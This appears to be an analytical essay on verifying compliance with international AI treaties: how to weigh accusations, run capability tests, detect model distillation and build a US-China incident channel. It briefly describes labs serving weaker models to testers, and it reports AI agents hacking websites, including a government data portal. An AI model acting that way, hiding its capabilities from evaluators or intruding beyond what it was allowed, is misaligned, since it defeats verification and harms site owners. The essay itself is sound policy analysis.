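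C should give more weight to a whistleblower who can speak to an international body than to an informant who reports only to A, because A has not selected the whistleblower's evidence, while the informant is just another secret source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats testimony as a supplementary but highly valuable check, because whistleblowers can provide information that foreign inspectors cannot otherwise get. Insiders can also lie for money or revenge. Baker and colleagues mention financial rewards to encourage whistleblowers, and these would attract fewer false reports if inspectors paid only after confirming what they were told.

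Some agreements might restrict AI research as well as large training runs, and research leaves fewer physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including several for finding covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so C could not get likelihood ratios from it.

### What the model can do and where it learned it

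If the trigger is a capability, a test of the model can be enough, without evidence about buildings or chips. Suppose the trigger is solving 60 percent of a certain kind of task. On a test of 100 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 55 percent would pass by luck 18 percent of the time, while one whose true rate is 65 percent would pass 88 percent of the time. A pass is therefore about 5 times as likely from the stronger model, which is its likelihood ratio. With 400 tasks, the chances are 2.5 and 98 percent, and the ratio is about 39.

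Adding tasks to a test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct errors that affect every task. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, the model would score too high every time the test was repeated. C would learn more from a test with new questions than from repeating the first one.

If B's laboratory has published the weights, C can run the tests itself or ask any government with enough hardware to run them. If the laboratory offers the model only through its own website, it might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a weaker model. Baker and colleagues mention this risk and add that the laboratory may have more powerful models it has never released. C should therefore give a high score more weight than a low one, because a model's abilities are easier to hide than to fake.

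A can test B's unpublished model only if B consents. B might consent more readily if the test used Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that can run A's secret test on B's secret model and reveal only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues think existing versions are probably hackable, which matters more between rivals than in a friendly trial.

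Capability tests provide little evidence of distillation, because it concerns how a model was trained. Washington renewed its distillation charge on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the agencies also said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

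The claim about the Chinese government needs separate evidence, because account records might show that a company copied a model but not which officials knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that failing to report would count as a sign of complicity. That inference is fair only if the government could be expected to notice the violation, and officials in Beijing could easily miss a few thousand false accounts on a foreign company's service.

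Planted answers could provide better evidence of copying than a model that calls itself Claude, as Kimi K3 did. An American company that suspected an account of copying its model could give the account a few harmless, distinctive falsehoods, such as an invented middle name for a minor character in a novel. If an innocent model had a one in ten chance of repeating each falsehood, it would repeat all of a set of five only once in 100,000 cases. C might still suspect that the falsehoods had spread to public websites, or that the company had questioned the published model first and then claimed to have planted its mistakes.

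### Who gains from a halt

C also has to judge A's motive, which depends partly on how advanced A's own laboratories are. Suppose the agreement says that once any laboratory crosses the trigger, every laboratory above a lower limit must stop. If A leads, its laboratories have to stop while others catch up to the limit, so a false alarm would hurt A. If A trails, its laboratories are still below the limit and can carry on, so a false alarm would help it. If the halt applies only to B, a false alarm would help A whether it leads or trails, because it would weaken a competitor.

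As before, C thinks an honest A would accuse an innocent laboratory 5 percent of the time. C's estimate of f, the probability that A makes the charge when it is false, also depends on how likely C thinks A is to accuse for its own benefit.

| A's position | Chance that A would accuse for its own benefit | f | C's confidence, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads and the halt binds both | 3 percent | 0.08 | 76 percent |
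| The halt binds only B | 30 percent | 0.34 | 43 percent |
| A trails and could carry on training | 60 percent | 0.62 | 29 percent |

A would win C's vote with the same words in the first row but not in the other two. But the result in the first row depends on how the halt works. If every laboratory in the world had to stop where it was, the halt would preserve A's lead, so A might welcome a false alarm.

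The United States leads in AI, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow American development because he thinks it could help China. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News in November, in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). "But I don't wanna put us in a deep second position." An American warning would therefore be quite credible if acting on it would stop American laboratories too. But the charges of 2026 led to talk of sanctions and chip limits for Chinese companies only, which would do little harm to American laboratories. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up.

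Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to verify China's compliance, and on China to verify America's, because each has an interest in catching the other. That interest is a good reason to expect both to keep watching, but a weaker reason to believe their accusations, because a state that wants to catch its rival may also want to invent a violation. The third country can learn more when a rival makes no accusation. If China watched American laboratories closely and had every reason to expose a breach, its failure to allege one would be modest evidence that there was none.

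A government is most believable when it reports a breach by its own laboratory, because it has no foreign source to protect and can let others examine the model. Suppose A would admit a real breach 10 percent of the time and, when there was no breach, would falsely admit one 0.2 percent of the time, perhaps to look powerful. An admission is then 50 times as likely if the breach is real, and it raises from 20 to 93 percent C's confidence that A's laboratory crossed the trigger.

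Such an admission can also help A's case against B without A releasing any more intelligence about B. Suppose C is 70 percent sure that B's laboratory carried out a run of a certain size, but thinks such a run has only a 30 percent chance of producing the forbidden capability. C is then 21 percent confident that B has the capability. If A shows that a run of the same size produced it in A's own laboratory, C might raise the 30 percent to 80, and its confidence about B would rise to 56 percent.

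OpenAI has already acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories, by contrast, were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

In October, outside researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map application. According to Khaleej Times, Tencent's AI division agreed that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", but said it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. This statement confirms what the agents did but doesn't establish the cause. Tencent had an interest in giving this explanation, which its test records could support or refute.

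### When pieces of evidence add up

An accuser usually presents several items together. Suppose A releases satellite pictures of a new data centre with a ratio of 2, shipping records for its chips with a ratio of 4, and an estimate of the size of the training run with a ratio of 3. If the items are independent, C can multiply the ratios:

2 × 4 × 3 = 24

C's odds rise from 1:4 to 6:1, which raises its confidence from 20 to 86 percent, and it would vote for a halt.

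But suppose A's analysts worked out the size of the run from the number of chips in the shipping records. The estimate then repeats information that C has already counted, so its ratio should be 1. The combined ratio falls to 8, which puts C's odds at 2 to 1 and its confidence at 67 percent. C would reach the 75 percent bar only if the estimate added enough new information to justify a ratio of at least 1.5.

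Evidence that depends on other evidence also fails with it. If the shipping records turn out to be forged, C has to discard the estimate too, and is left with the satellite pictures and 33 percent confidence. So C should ask whether the estimate would have looked the same if the shipping records had been wrong. C can't tell from a tearline that reads "multiple sources". A could answer the question without naming anyone, by stating which of its conclusions would still hold if it dropped each source in turn.

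C can also go wrong by adding up support for separate claims. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of each step in A's case: that the data centre exists, that it held the chips if it exists, that the laboratory carried out the run if it had the chips, and that the run produced the capability. Its confidence in the whole case should be 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. A direct test of the model would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the earlier steps.

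A violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the weight of a clean inspection report also depends on how well inspectors can detect violations by that route. If inspectors would detect a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, B will use a hidden data centre. A report that finds nothing should then lower C's estimate of the chance of a violation from 20 to 15 percent. If C mistakenly used the 90 percent figure, its estimate would fall to 2 percent.

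At 67 percent confidence, C has options between doing nothing and a halt. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings, from least to most burdensome: ask for clarification, investigate a particular point, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause, or impose partial penalties. C would accept an inspection at 25 percent confidence, so A's evidence would be more than enough to justify one. An accuser with a case this strong would do better to ask for an inspection than to demand a halt and lose the vote.

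### Proposals for making evidence easier to believe

Governments could agree on tests and thresholds before anyone makes an accusation. This would stop A from choosing a test after seeing the results. If A could pick from 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would flag it. Agreeing in advance would also stop B's friends from raising their standard whenever A came close to meeting it.

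The governments would still have to update the limit on operations. As developers find more efficient methods, smaller runs can produce the same capability while staying below a fixed limit. Lowering the limit brings more laboratories under the rule and makes violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. Baker and colleagues add that a rule based on operations or test scores may not capture the danger governments care about.

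An accuser or a laboratory could also fingerprint its evidence before a dispute. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. An American company could publish the string for its list of planted falsehoods in June and reveal the list after a Chinese company released a model in July. Anyone could then recompute the string and confirm that the list had existed, unaltered, in June, so the American company could not have copied it from the model's mistakes. A laboratory in B could likewise publish a fingerprint of its training logs every week, to show that it had not rewritten them after a charge.

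A fingerprint proves that a file is old, not that its contents are true. The laboratory could fingerprint false logs, or keep separate logs for a secret run. An accuser could fingerprint 100 lists of guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to match. States would therefore need to register their fingerprints in one place and disclose how many they had made. Even then, a file's age would not show how its author got the information.

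Reciprocal inspection would put A's laboratories under the same checks as B's. This would show that A is willing to accept a burden, and it would give B a reason to admit inspectors. Seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors.

The main obstacle to inspection is that visitors could steal an AI laboratory's secrets. A model's weights fit on a few disks, and the leading state has more to lose than the trailing one. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters, jointly secured by both sides, that could examine a model and release only the result. Neither these clusters nor ordinary inspections would help with an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on watching known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Only two of the eight proposals include cyber or signals intelligence, which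 a state might need to learn of a hidden site.

A neutral technical panel could read A's file in confidence and report to countries that lack their own experts. Choosing its members would be difficult, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for American or Chinese companies. The panel could include experts nominated by each side and publish how they voted. A vote against B from B's own nominee would carry the most weight, but B could prevent one by choosing someone who would never vote against it. A panel that required unanimity would then never rule against anyone.

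Penalties for false accusations work only if somebody can expose a lie, which is unlikely for a charge of distillation. They could also silence honest accusers. Suppose an honest accuser is 80 percent sure of a violation, gains 10 if it is right, and incurs a penalty if it is wrong. Speaking up gains it 2 on average if the penalty is 30 but loses it 2 if the penalty is 50, so the larger penalty would keep it quiet about a violation that probably happened.

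An agreement could avoid some of this by penalising an accuser that refuses to show the panel its file, but not one whose evidence was reasonable and turned out to be wrong. The panel would then have to judge whether a refusal was necessary to protect a source, without seeing the source's report.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these matters. On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026),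 they also agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House gave no date for opening the US-China channel for AI incidents, and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. If a stolen model counted, Washington could use the channel to raise its distillation accusations with Beijing privately.

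The channel could be most useful for reports about a government's own side. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

An explanation could be more credible if it comes early. Suppose Beijing finds American agents in its electricity grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would report an accident before Beijing noticed it 60 percent of the time, and would falsely report an attack as an accident that early 5 percent of the time, an early report makes Beijing 92 percent confident that it was an accident. If Washington responds only after Beijing complains, it might claim an accident 90 percent of the time when there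 was one and 80 percent of the time when there was an attack. Beijing's confidence would then rise only to 53 percent. An early report depends on the company telling its government quickly, which a hotline between the two capitals cannot ensure.

Officials expected to work out the channel's details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said earlier that month that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would help them work towards agreed tests, although they could share methods without agreeing on what counts as a pass.

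Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both of them saw at least minimal safeguards as positive. When reporters asked what those would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Their public positions remained far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

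The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Other governments have Bessent's account but little that would help them detect a violation, since satellites and chip records cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order.

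Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to make the channel more useful by agreeing on a written definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one.
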